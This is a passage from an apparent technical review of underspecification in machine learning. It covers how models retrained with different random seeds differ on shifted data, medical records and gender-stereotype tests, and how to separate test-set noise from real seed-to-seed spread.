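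Suppose the test set has two images and half the runs misclassify each. The error on each image then has a variance of 1/4 across runs, so the second term is (1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 1/8. If the errors are independent, a quarter of the runs misclassify neither image, half misclassify one and a quarter misclassify both, so the variance of the error rate is also 1/8 and the estimate is zero. If the same runs misclassify both images, the other runs really are better. The variance of the error rate is then 1/4, and the estimate is 2 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4.

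If errors were independent, the test accuracy of the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149, and the estimated true spread is only 0.033 points. After four passes through the training data, the expected standard deviation was 0.22 points and the observed one was 0.56, which leaves an estimated true spread of 0.52.

With only two classes, the noise can be predicted without any retraining. Jordan's formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. Let q be the share of runs that label an image "cat". The image is a cat with probability q, in which case a share 1 − q of the runs are wrong, and otherwise a share q are wrong. The expected error is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single run's result on that image is q(1 − q), exactly half as much.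 Averaging over n images gives

variance of test accuracy ≈ error/(2n),

provided that the true spread is negligible. With 5% error and 10,000 test images, this is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, and its square root is about 0.0016, or 0.16 points. The best of 100 equally good networks would then beat the average by about 0.4 points through luck alone. The formula closely matched the observed variation on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

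The standard error for a single model with the same accuracy and test set is larger, at 0.22 points, because it also includes chance variation in which images are in the test set, which is common to all seeds evaluated on that set.

Independent errors cannot explain the larger spreads on ImageNet-C. For a mean accuracy p on n images, such errors produce a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For pixelated images, with p = 0.197 and n = 50,000, the limit is 0.18 percentage points, but the accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

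### The true spread on familiar and unfamiliar images

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and applied the estimator to five test sets.

| Test set | What it contains | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | photographs from the training source | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
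| ObjectNet | objects in varied settings and positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures and the like | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 |

If all the variation between seeds were test-set noise, the estimates of real variation would be close to zero for every test set. On the ordinary validation set, nearly all of the raw standard deviation of 0.118 points was noise. On sketches, however, the networks differ by more than noise can explain.

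The result also strengthens the case for underspecification. By the estimator's measure, these networks differ even less on ordinary photographs than their raw scores do, and their differences on sketches are real. The differences on sketches are small, however. Among 50 networks, one pair would typically differ by more than a point on sketches, whereas the BERT copies differed by up to 50 points on word-overlap pairs.

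Noise in the clean scores weakens one part of the ImageNet-C argument, the low correlations. In Jordan's networks, only about 8% of the variance in clean scores reflects true differences (0.034² divided by 0.118²). Even if a network's accuracy on sketches depended entirely on its true clean accuracy, the observed correlation could not exceed about 0.29, which a study of 50 networks could barely distinguish from zero. Jordan's 1,000 networks give a better test. Clean accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in sketch accuracy, well below the 8% ceiling, so true clean accuracy is probably only weakly related to sketch accuracy. Whether the low correlation comes from noise or from a weak relationship, the validation score is of little use to a developer choosing a seed.

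Clean accuracy is a much better guide to performance on shifted data when the models differ in more than their seed. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. Their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and on sketches rose almost linearly with their clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can therefore help a developer choose an architecture, but it is less useful for choosing among seeds of one architecture, because their clean accuracies are almost the same.

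### Why the starting weights matter outside the training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation of why seeds differ more on unfamiliar images. They analysed logistic regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the input's features. Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input, so training cannot change the weights in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary from zero. The final weights are

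w = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs),

where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose one feature records whether a photograph contains snow, and no training photograph does. The feature is always 0 during training, so its weight never changes. One run might start with a snow weight of 0.5 and another with −0.5. The two models give identical predictions on photographs without snow but can give opposite predictions on photographs with snow. The random directions in the random-feature networks had a similar effect.

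The theorem predicts little variation between seeds when the new data contain the same kinds of input as the training data, but in different proportions. If most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, every run learns to use the setting, which is a structural failure. Jordan's figures are consistent with the theorem because the variance on sketches, which look unlike most training images, is 13 times the variance on ImageNet-V2. However, the proof does not extend to deep networks, and the BERT copies varied widely even though a few of their training pairs contradicted the shortcut.

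Training can also magnify tiny differences. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as much as networks with entirely different seeds (5.19%). Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness from training and found the same sensitivity to a single weight. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were far more stable, but additional pretraining made some language models less stable.

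In Jordan's long runs, accuracy varied as much when only the initial weights changed as when the initial weights, the data order and the random image alterations all changed. Fixing one source of randomness therefore may not make training much more repeatable. The source can matter, however. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, the accuracy of small networks that recognised spoken letters varied more with the initial weights (a standard deviation of about 1.7 points) than with the data order (about 1 point).

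### Newer measurements of the spread

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a way to make ResNet-18 more robust and reports results for eight seeds. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.2% to 37.6%. The paper describes the variance as minimal, and every seed beat the ordinary network's 32.9% on ImageNet-C. But the improvement ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the method could look more than three times as effective with one seed as with another. One exceptional seed accounts for much of that range.

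Differences between networks are much larger when the test measures invariance rather than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they tried to prove that no pixel change within a small limit could alter the network's answer. At one limit, the proof succeeded for 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, partly because they stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy.

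Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's split-half test. Digit networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of about 0.96, so the differences between those networks are real. For networks that detected frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. They conclude that robustness on one test set may not carry over to another, but noise could explain much of this result. At most of the limits they tried, the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, and noise alone could produce 4 to 5 points on 100 images if the results on each image were independent.

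Models trained from different random seeds can differ even on the usual measure of quality. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares 25 retrained image generators on how closely their pictures resemble real ones. Scores varied three to five times as much between generators as between new sets of samples from one generator, depending on the version of the score.

### Why an accuracy score does not identify the feature

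Suppose two networks score 18% and 22% on pixelated photographs. The better one may rely more on outlines, or less on the fine textures that pixelation destroys, or the edges of the blocks may affect it less. The scores show that the networks differ, but not which explanation is right. Equal scores are no more informative, because two networks can fail on different images for different reasons.

Among Jordan's networks, accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures. It explained only 0.1% of the variance on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Whatever helps a network with drawings therefore doesn't also help it with unusual settings.

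A test score can show which rule a model uses if the candidate rules give opposite answers on the test. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on sentences that fit two grammatical rules, one based on word order and one on sentence structure. With one mixture of training data, models trained from some random seeds scored 0% on the test sentences and others scored 80% to 100%, depending on which rule they had learned, so the average score would have described almost none of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the internal workings of retrained language models. Their abrupt gains on a task came when they learned particular patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the processing of the current one.

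### How to run and report a retraining study

Researchers should choose the seeds, the stress tests and how close models must score to count as "equally good" before they see any results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for agents that act in simulated mazes, is a good example. Its written plan fixed 30 seeds before the first run, and both designs used them.

The number of runs needed depends on what the study is meant to show. Two runs can prove that a pipeline returns different models if the gap between them is large enough. Measuring the spread takes more runs, because a standard deviation estimated from 10 runs is typically off by about a quarter, and one from 50 runs by about a tenth.

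For stress-test differences to be evidence of underspecification, the runs must also be equally good on the ordinary task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated true spread in validation accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger model were worse in ways ordinary validation could identify, so their failures on a stress test would not be evidence of underspecification.

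Researchers should save the result for every run on every test example, since Jordan's estimator is calculated from them. They can then report each test's mean and standard deviation, the share of the variance that is noise, and the correlation with validation accuracy. They can also check whether differences are real by using a larger test set, which reduces only the noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how unequally speech recognition models treated different accents. When the test set grew from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. The differences between seeds were therefore real, but they mostly reflected overall accuracy, since adjusting for each model's total error rate left only 4% of the variance in the accent measure.

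Claims that one method beats another need a further allowance for seeds. If S runs of a method each take the same test of n items once, the variance of the mean score is

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(item)/n + σ²(rest)/(Sn).

The terms stand for real differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between items, and everything else, including the tendency of particular seeds to fail on particular items. Adding test items shrinks the last two terms, but only more training runs can reduce the first. More runs do not reduce the error from the choice of items, and Wang points out that repeating training on a fixed test set does not measure that error either.

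If the true seed spread is one point and each method is run once, the difference between two methods has a standard error of at least √2, or about 1.4 points, however large the test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* simulated the same seed spread and found that safely claiming superiority required a gap of more than about three points. That spread came from medical studies with at most a few hundred test cases, so it probably includes some test-set noise, and the three-point threshold may be too strict for larger test sets.

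## Medical models that differ on new cameras, skin types and hospital routines

Hospital records contain information about patients' bodies, such as blood test results, and about the hospital's routines, which mostly determine details like the time of a blood draw. Routines differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that relies on them may become less accurate after a change in shift schedules, even if the patients stay the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tests for this by editing the information about routines in patients' records and comparing how retrained models respond.

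### Fifteen networks that predict kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it largely from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a DeepMind network that predicts the injury up to 48 hours ahead. They used the records of 703,782 US veterans, with each patient's history divided into six-hour periods.

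The network is recurrent, meaning it processes the periods in order and updates an internal memory after each one. The formula for the update is called the cell. D'Amour and colleagues trained five networks with each of three types of cell, changing only the random seed between networks of the same type.

They scored the 15 networks on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that set off an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so the area under the precision-recall curve is used to summarise performance across all thresholds. After an adjustment for how rare the injury is, the networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

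### Moving the clock and removing blood tests

In these records, kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, as part of a broad set of routine tests. When doctors are worried about a patient, they often order extra measurements at other hours, with a shorter list of tests. A creatinine test at midnight with few others therefore suggests that a doctor was already concerned, whatever the result. A network could use the time and number of tests to predict kidney injury without learning much about kidney function.

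D'Amour and colleagues made two edits to the test records. The first moved each patient's whole history by a fixed number of hours, leaving the measurements and their order unchanged. The second also deleted the blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose kidney injury. A model of physiology should make the same predictions after the first edit, because a creatinine level that doubles in a day is equally alarming at any hour. Its predictions also shouldn't depend on which tests the doctor ordered. In the terms of counterfactual invariance, Z is the time of day for the first edit and the choice of tests for the second.

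The networks did worse on the edited records, and their scores spread further apart. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the 15, which D'Amour and colleagues calculated separately for each quarter of the day. (These gaps are comparable with one another but not with the overall range above.)

| Test records | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.14 to 1.22 points |
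| Time of day shifted | 1.40 to 1.64 points |
| Time shifted and blood tests removed | 1.64 to 1.96 points |

With both edits, the gap grew by roughly half, a modest increase compared with the spread among the BERT copies. Much of the gap is also between cell types rather than seeds, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the seed alone. It still matters to a developer who chose the cell type arbitrarily.

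D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that had the same type of cell and differed only in their random seed. For each network, they recorded every point in a patient's stay at which the two edits together changed its decision from "at risk" to "not at risk" or the reverse. The edits changed many of both networks' decisions, but at largely different points. So even if two networks lose about the same accuracy on average, a change in hospital routine could lead them to miss different patients. The study counted points in time, not patients, so a patient with a long stay can contribute many.

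Some of this difference would appear even if both networks relied on the clock equally. A decision changes only if the estimated risk crosses the alarm threshold, so cases already close to the threshold are the most likely to change. Two networks with slightly different risk estimates have different cases near the threshold, so a small disturbance of the same size would change different decisions. Comparing the changes in estimated risk directly would better show whether the networks differ in how much they rely on the clock.

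### Whether ignoring the clock costs accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues also trained a network without timestamps. It scored 36.8 on ordinary held-out data, slightly above the best of the 15 networks trained with timestamps. One network is too few to show that removing timestamps improves the score, but there is no sign that it lowers it.

If the timestamps had supplied useful information that the network could get nowhere else, removing them should have lowered the score. A developer could instead have left them out with no visible loss in validation performance, so the network's use of them doesn't look like a structural failure.

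However, removing the timestamps did not remove the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues could still predict it from the network with 85% accuracy, against about 25% for guessing among four equally common periods. Other features evidently reveal the hour, probably including the selection of tests. The network may have kept its score because it could reconstruct what the developers had taken away. The result shows that deleting the column is free, which is a weaker claim than that true invariance to time of day is free. (It is also possible that the network carried information about the hour without using it. Shifting the clock cannot settle this, because the network has no timestamps to shift.)

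The edits are also imperfect tests of reliance on hospital routine because, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, neither signal reflects routine alone. Kidney function varies over the day, so a good physiological model might make some use of the time. The problem is greater for the blood tests, because the deleted results contained medical information. A model that used signs of infection to predict kidney injury would do worse without them, even if it didn't rely on routine. The time shift alone is therefore the cleaner test, and it produced the smaller increase in spread.

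### An unfamiliar camera

The same paper includes two experiments on medical images. In the first, the model is trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a pretrained network, varying only the random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the copies on photographs from several types of camera, including one missing from the training data. Clinics use many types of camera, so a screening program could easily encounter one that its model wasn't trained on.

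The copies had similar AUCs on the ordinary test set but differed more on the new camera. The increase in standard deviation was 2.47 times its standard error (z = 2.47). If the true standard deviations were equal, an increase this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. Ten copies give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its existence.

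Two of the copies also differed in their calibration curves, which compare the risks a model predicts with the share of patients who have the disease. The curves were almost identical on each familiar camera but clearly different on the new one. AUC alone could have missed this, since it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it might refer quite different numbers of patients after buying the new camera, depending on which copy it had installed.

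As with other tests on shifted data, neither result shows which feature is responsible, because a new camera can change color, sharpness and framing at once. The kidney experiment gives better evidence on this question because the experimenters chose what to change.

### Ten skin classifiers, judged by skin type

In their second imaging experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs, again varying only the starting weights. They divided the test photographs by skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. For some skin types, accuracy varied more between copies than it did overall. An auditor could therefore have found a larger accuracy gap between skin types in one copy than in another, although the same pipeline produced both.

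The statistical support is mixed. A test of whether the copies differed by more than chance gave p = 0.03 for type IV and p = 0.29 for type II. Equally good copies could easily show a spread like the one on type II. The type IV result is suggestive, but running two tests raises the chance of a false positive. The standard correction doubles the smaller p-value to 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The tests were exploratory, and confirming the type IV result would require more copies and more photographs.

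Small groups of photographs produce large chance differences in accuracy. If ten equally good copies of a model each classify about 70% of a group of 500 photographs correctly, the best could easily score 6 points higher than the worst through test-set noise alone. Jordan's method of subtracting that noise would help here too.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a logistic regression, across 158 groups of patients. It ranked the groups by an index that combines the gap between the models' AUCs with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 and over ranked highest, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Only the broader group of all heart patients had both a clear difference between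 the models and enough patients to support it. In simulations, very small groups also produced too many false alarms.

The logistic regression's AUC was almost 0.05 below the best candidate's, which exceeds the study's tolerance of 0.02, so these two models were not equally good overall. Their disagreement is a reason to check predictions for heart patients, but it isn't evidence of underspecification.

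### A larger count of unstable diagnoses

Later work has used many more than ten copies. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, such as chest X-rays and photographs of blood cells. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

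In the main experiments, the share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. An image counted as unstable if even one network differed from the rest, so the 50% can include images on which 49 of the 50 networks agreed. The breast ultrasound dataset was also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images.

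Lockfisch and colleagues describe nearly all the networks as statistically indistinguishable in accuracy because the networks' confidence intervals overlapped. This is a lenient test. On breast ultrasound, networks counted as equivalent even when their accuracies differed by up to 16 points. When the researchers compared each network with one chosen in advance, on the same test images, between 35% and 100% of the others were indistinguishable from it, depending on the dataset and architecture. Many networks still count as equally good under this stricter test, but some of the disagreement between networks comes from ones that are less accurate.

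Lockfisch and colleagues suggest making a diagnosis only when several networks agree and sending the other cases to a doctor. This usually made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and more stable. On X-rays, though, the networks shared some errors, which checking for agreement can't detect.

### A prostate-cancer model with implausible risk curves

Clinicians often know more about a feature than whether it should matter. They may know the direction of its effect. All else being equal, a more advanced tumour should never improve a patient's predicted chance of survival. Written as a condition on the model f, where xⱼ is the stage and the other features stay fixed,

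f(xⱼ = a) ≥ f(xⱼ = b) whenever a < b.

Like counterfactual invariance, this requirement compares the outputs for two versions of one patient, and validation accuracy doesn't check it.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, checked this for models that predict whether a prostate-cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. They had records of 85,432 patients, three quarters of whom survived that long. They first asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival, and settled on nine features that should only lower it, including age and several measures of the tumour. They trained boosted decision trees, which add many small trees together, on 68,345 of the patients.

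To see how the model used a feature, the researchers set it to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each possible value. The model had a respectable AUC of 0.77, but over some ranges a later tumour stage or a higher level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, raised the predicted chance of survival. This happened even at values that were common in the data, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain it.

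Vallon and colleagues then retrained the model with the nine directions as constraints. Its curves now agreed with the clinicians' answers, and its AUC was again 0.77. To test whether this depended on the amount of data, they drew 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models did better than the unconstrained ones with 100 or 200 patients and equally well with more. The two kinds of model made different predictions for individual patients at every size.

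Vallon and colleagues tested whether the models were so flexible that any constraint would be harmless. They reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival had to rise with age and tumour stage, and the reversed models did significantly worse at every size. The data therefore support the overall directions that the clinicians gave. They don't determine the smaller rises and dips, but clinical knowledge can settle those without a loss of accuracy.

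Each curve changes one feature while fixing the others, which can create impossible cases, as swapping criminal records between defendants did. The model uses both the overall stage of a cancer and the stage of the original tumour. Doctors assign the overall stage partly from the tumour stage, so some points on the tumour-stage curve describe combinations that no patient could have. A rise at those points still violates the stated requirement, but it may never affect a real patient.

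Clinicians did not reliably prefer the constrained model when they inspected individual cases. Six clinicians reviewed 216 patients in total. For each patient, they compared two charts of the five features that contributed most to the prediction, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and chose the better. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with chance, but they chose it more often when the two models' feature contributions differed more (p = 0.031). Each model was trained on only 400 patients, and no two clinicians judged the same patient, so the experiment provides little evidence about how consistent such judgements are. It does suggest that the five clinicians' general rules were more useful for correcting the model than case-by-case inspection would have been.

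### When one imaging model beats another

Seed variation also affects the published comparisons that hospitals might use to choose a model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour), claimed an improvement that had more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate covered only the noise from a limited number of test patients.

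The paper adds the seed. For two segmentation methods A and B, it takes the squared standard error of the difference to be

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across patients, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test patients, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The scores are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The paper uses s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01 for both methods. Putting these values into the formula gives the smallest lead that keeps the chance of a false claim below 5%, shown here in hundredths of the Dice score:

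| Test patients | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

The seed raises the requirement by about a third with 100 test patients and triples it with 1,000, because the larger test set removes most of the other noise. In the paper's classification simulations, even a lead of six percentage points was unreliable with fewer than 300 test patients.

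The value of δ is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from small test sets and is only roughly the middle of the range, 0.002 to 0.024, found in studies of seven imaging tasks. For the classification tasks, those studies measured the spread in AUC, but the simulation applies it to accuracy.

The seed term also applies only to claims about a training method, which matter when someone will train it again, for instance on a hospital's own scans. A hospital choosing between two trained networks needs only the first part of the formula, because each network's seed is fixed. Averaging several networks into an ensemble reduces the seed term. In one of the seven tasks, finding cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.024 for single networks and 0.005 for ensembles.

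## Language models pretrained from different seeds, and their use of gender stereotypes

Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Pretraining needs no labels, because the right answers are already in the text. It takes much more computation than fine-tuning, so many developers download the same pretrained model and only fine-tune it. The hundred BERT copies that varied so much on HANS all came from one pretrained model, so comparing them could not reveal the effect of the pretraining seed.

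### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

To measure that difference, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, which gave 100 models. If the pretraining seed matters, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

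One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers used sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "a woman is walking" (W), "a man is walking" (M) and "a doctor is walking" (D). They calculated

sim(W, D) − sim(M, D),

where sim is the model's similarity score for a pair of sentences. A doctor can be a man or a woman, so the difference should be zero. If a model scores the first pair 0.5 and the second 0.7, the difference is −0.2, and the model associates doctors more with men. This is a contrastive test in which Z is the gender of the person walking. The researchers calculated the difference for many professions and correlated it with the percentage of women in each, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

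The other task was pronoun resolution, deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", the context shows that "she" is the mechanic. The test replaces "she" with "he" and measures how much the model's probability for "mechanic" changes.

| | Sentence similarity | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the ordinary test | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.960 to 0.965 |
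| Correlation of gender differences with employment statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between the ordinary score and that correlation | 0.21 | 0.08 |

(The ordinary score is the correlation with people's own ratings for sentence similarity, and accuracy for pronoun resolution.)

Even the least stereotyped models had a clearly positive correlation, so all 100 share some of the bias. The seeds change how closely a model follows the statistics. The range for pronoun resolution is about as wide as the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers found between different types of model.

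The correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. Tiny differences could still produce a high correlation if they followed the employment figures closely. A model that associated every profession with men to about the same degree would clearly violate counterfactual invariance, but its correlation could be near zero.

### Which seed matters, and whether stereotypes help accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues conclude from the weak rank correlations that accurate models don't need strong gender correlations. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0 to 0.40 for sentence similarity and from −0.13 to 0.28 for pronoun resolution. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be for 100 independent models, but the models come from only five pretrainings. A moderate relationship is still possible. But the most and least stereotyped pronoun models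 differ by at most half a point of accuracy, so accuracy would be little help to a developer choosing between them.

The pretraining seed had a systematic effect on stereotype use. To measure it, the researchers used the F statistic, which compares the variation between the five pretrainings with the variation within each. It should be about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. For gender correlation it was 9.66 on sentence similarity and 7.91 on pronoun resolution. With 20 fine-tunings per pretraining, the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed is roughly

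(F − 1)/(F + 19),

or 30% and 26%. The rest comes from fine-tuning. A developer who downloads a pretrained model therefore inherits part of its tendency to stereotype, but can still get quite different results by fine-tuning it again. Five pretrainings are too few for precise shares.

In a further analysis, the researchers took 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained model and, without starting from the employment statistics, looked for the main pattern in how the models' similarity scores differed from the average. This pattern accounted for 22% of the variation. At its extremes, it separated models that treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "carpenter", as contradictory from models that did not. At least on sentences written to test for gender stereotypes, these stereotypes were thus one of the main things on which these models disagreed, although they performed almost equally well.

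### Stereotypes before fine-tuning, and other shortcuts

StereoSet tests a pretrained model directly. Each item is a text with a gap and three ways to fill it: one fits a stereotype, one goes against it, and one makes no sense. The benchmark combines how often the model prefers the sensible options with how often it picks the stereotype.

The overall scores of the five pretrained BERT models spanned 3.35 points. That was more than the range among the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, architecture and training data. A ranking of those six based on one training run each might have been different with other seeds.

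The five models also differed more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how often they chose a sensible option. We would expect this from underspecification, because pretraining rewards sensible completions much more directly than it rewards or punishes stereotypes. Scores for single categories, such as race or religion, varied more than the overall scores, probably partly because each category contains fewer items and so its score is noisier.

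D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five models on the MNLI sentence pairs, again 20 times each. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but scores on stress tests varied much more. Some of these tests add spelling mistakes or a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true". By the formula above, the pretraining seed accounts for about 55% of the variance on one of the spelling tests but only 16% on HANS. Scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, so a model that does not rely on one shortcut may still rely on another.

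### Twenty-five pretrainings and an attempt to reduce the bias

*The MultiBERTs* repeats the experiment with 25 pretrainings of a smaller BERT. It freezes each pretrained model, trains a small pronoun classifier on top, and tests the result on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy on these sentences was fairly steady at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed.

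They then continued pretraining each model on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). So it seems possible to reduce the stereotype without losing much accuracy, although they measured accuracy on the bias test's own sentences, not on ordinary held-out data.

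After the extra training, the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. A researcher who compared a model that had the extra training with a model from another seed that didn't could have missed the improvement, or even concluded that the training made the bias worse. Comparing each model with its own earlier version avoids this problem.

Models trained on swapped text from scratch cannot be paired in this way. Their average correlation was 0.19, which appeared to be a further improvement. The p-value for this improvement was 0.005 when the calculation allowed only for differences between seeds, but 0.132 when it also allowed for the choice of occupations. Even with 25 seeds per method, 60 occupations were too few to establish whether the improvement was real.

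### Whether larger models converge

BERT fills in gaps in text, whereas most current language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied next-token models with 14 million to 410 million weights. It added 45 new pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

Training followed mostly the same course across seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in training loss. Ordinary monitoring would have caught them, so they are not evidence of underspecification.

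Individual answers agreed less well than average accuracy. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, that means they gave the same answer to 62.5% of them. Models this small often guess, so much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with stable differences in the features they use.

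The gender-bias scores varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written items, rather than to real differences in bias. The BERT results only partly rule out this explanation. Twenty fine-tunings of one pretrained model tended to share its level of bias, which random noise in each model's score would not produce. But all the models were tested on the same sentences, so the differences might not hold for other sentences about the same professions.

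Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure how similar the models' full predictions were. For each piece of text, they calculated the KL divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token,

KL(p_A‖p_B) = Σ_s p_A(s) log[p_A(s)/p_B(s)],

where s runs over all possible tokens. They then averaged it over texts and pairs of seeds. The divergence changed in four phases:

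| Training steps | What the models do | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give all tokens nearly equal probability | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Start to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Refine their use of context | Falls slowly in larger models |

The models' loss kept falling during the third phase, so all of them were getting closer to the real distribution of text while moving away from each other. The larger models later converged again, but the smallest did not and finished about as far apart as they had started.

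By the end of training, the models agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they agreed less than they had before training. The trend with size suggests that models with billions of weights would agree more closely, but the largest models in the experiment had 410 million.

### Why similar predictions can come from different features

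Low average divergence can hide large differences in rare contexts. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a pronoun whose prediction depends on a gender stereotype. Model A gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1, while model B gives each 0.5. The divergence on that token is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37,

but it adds only 0.000037 to the average over all tokens. Two models could look almost identical by this measure and still differ greatly on a test for stereotypes.

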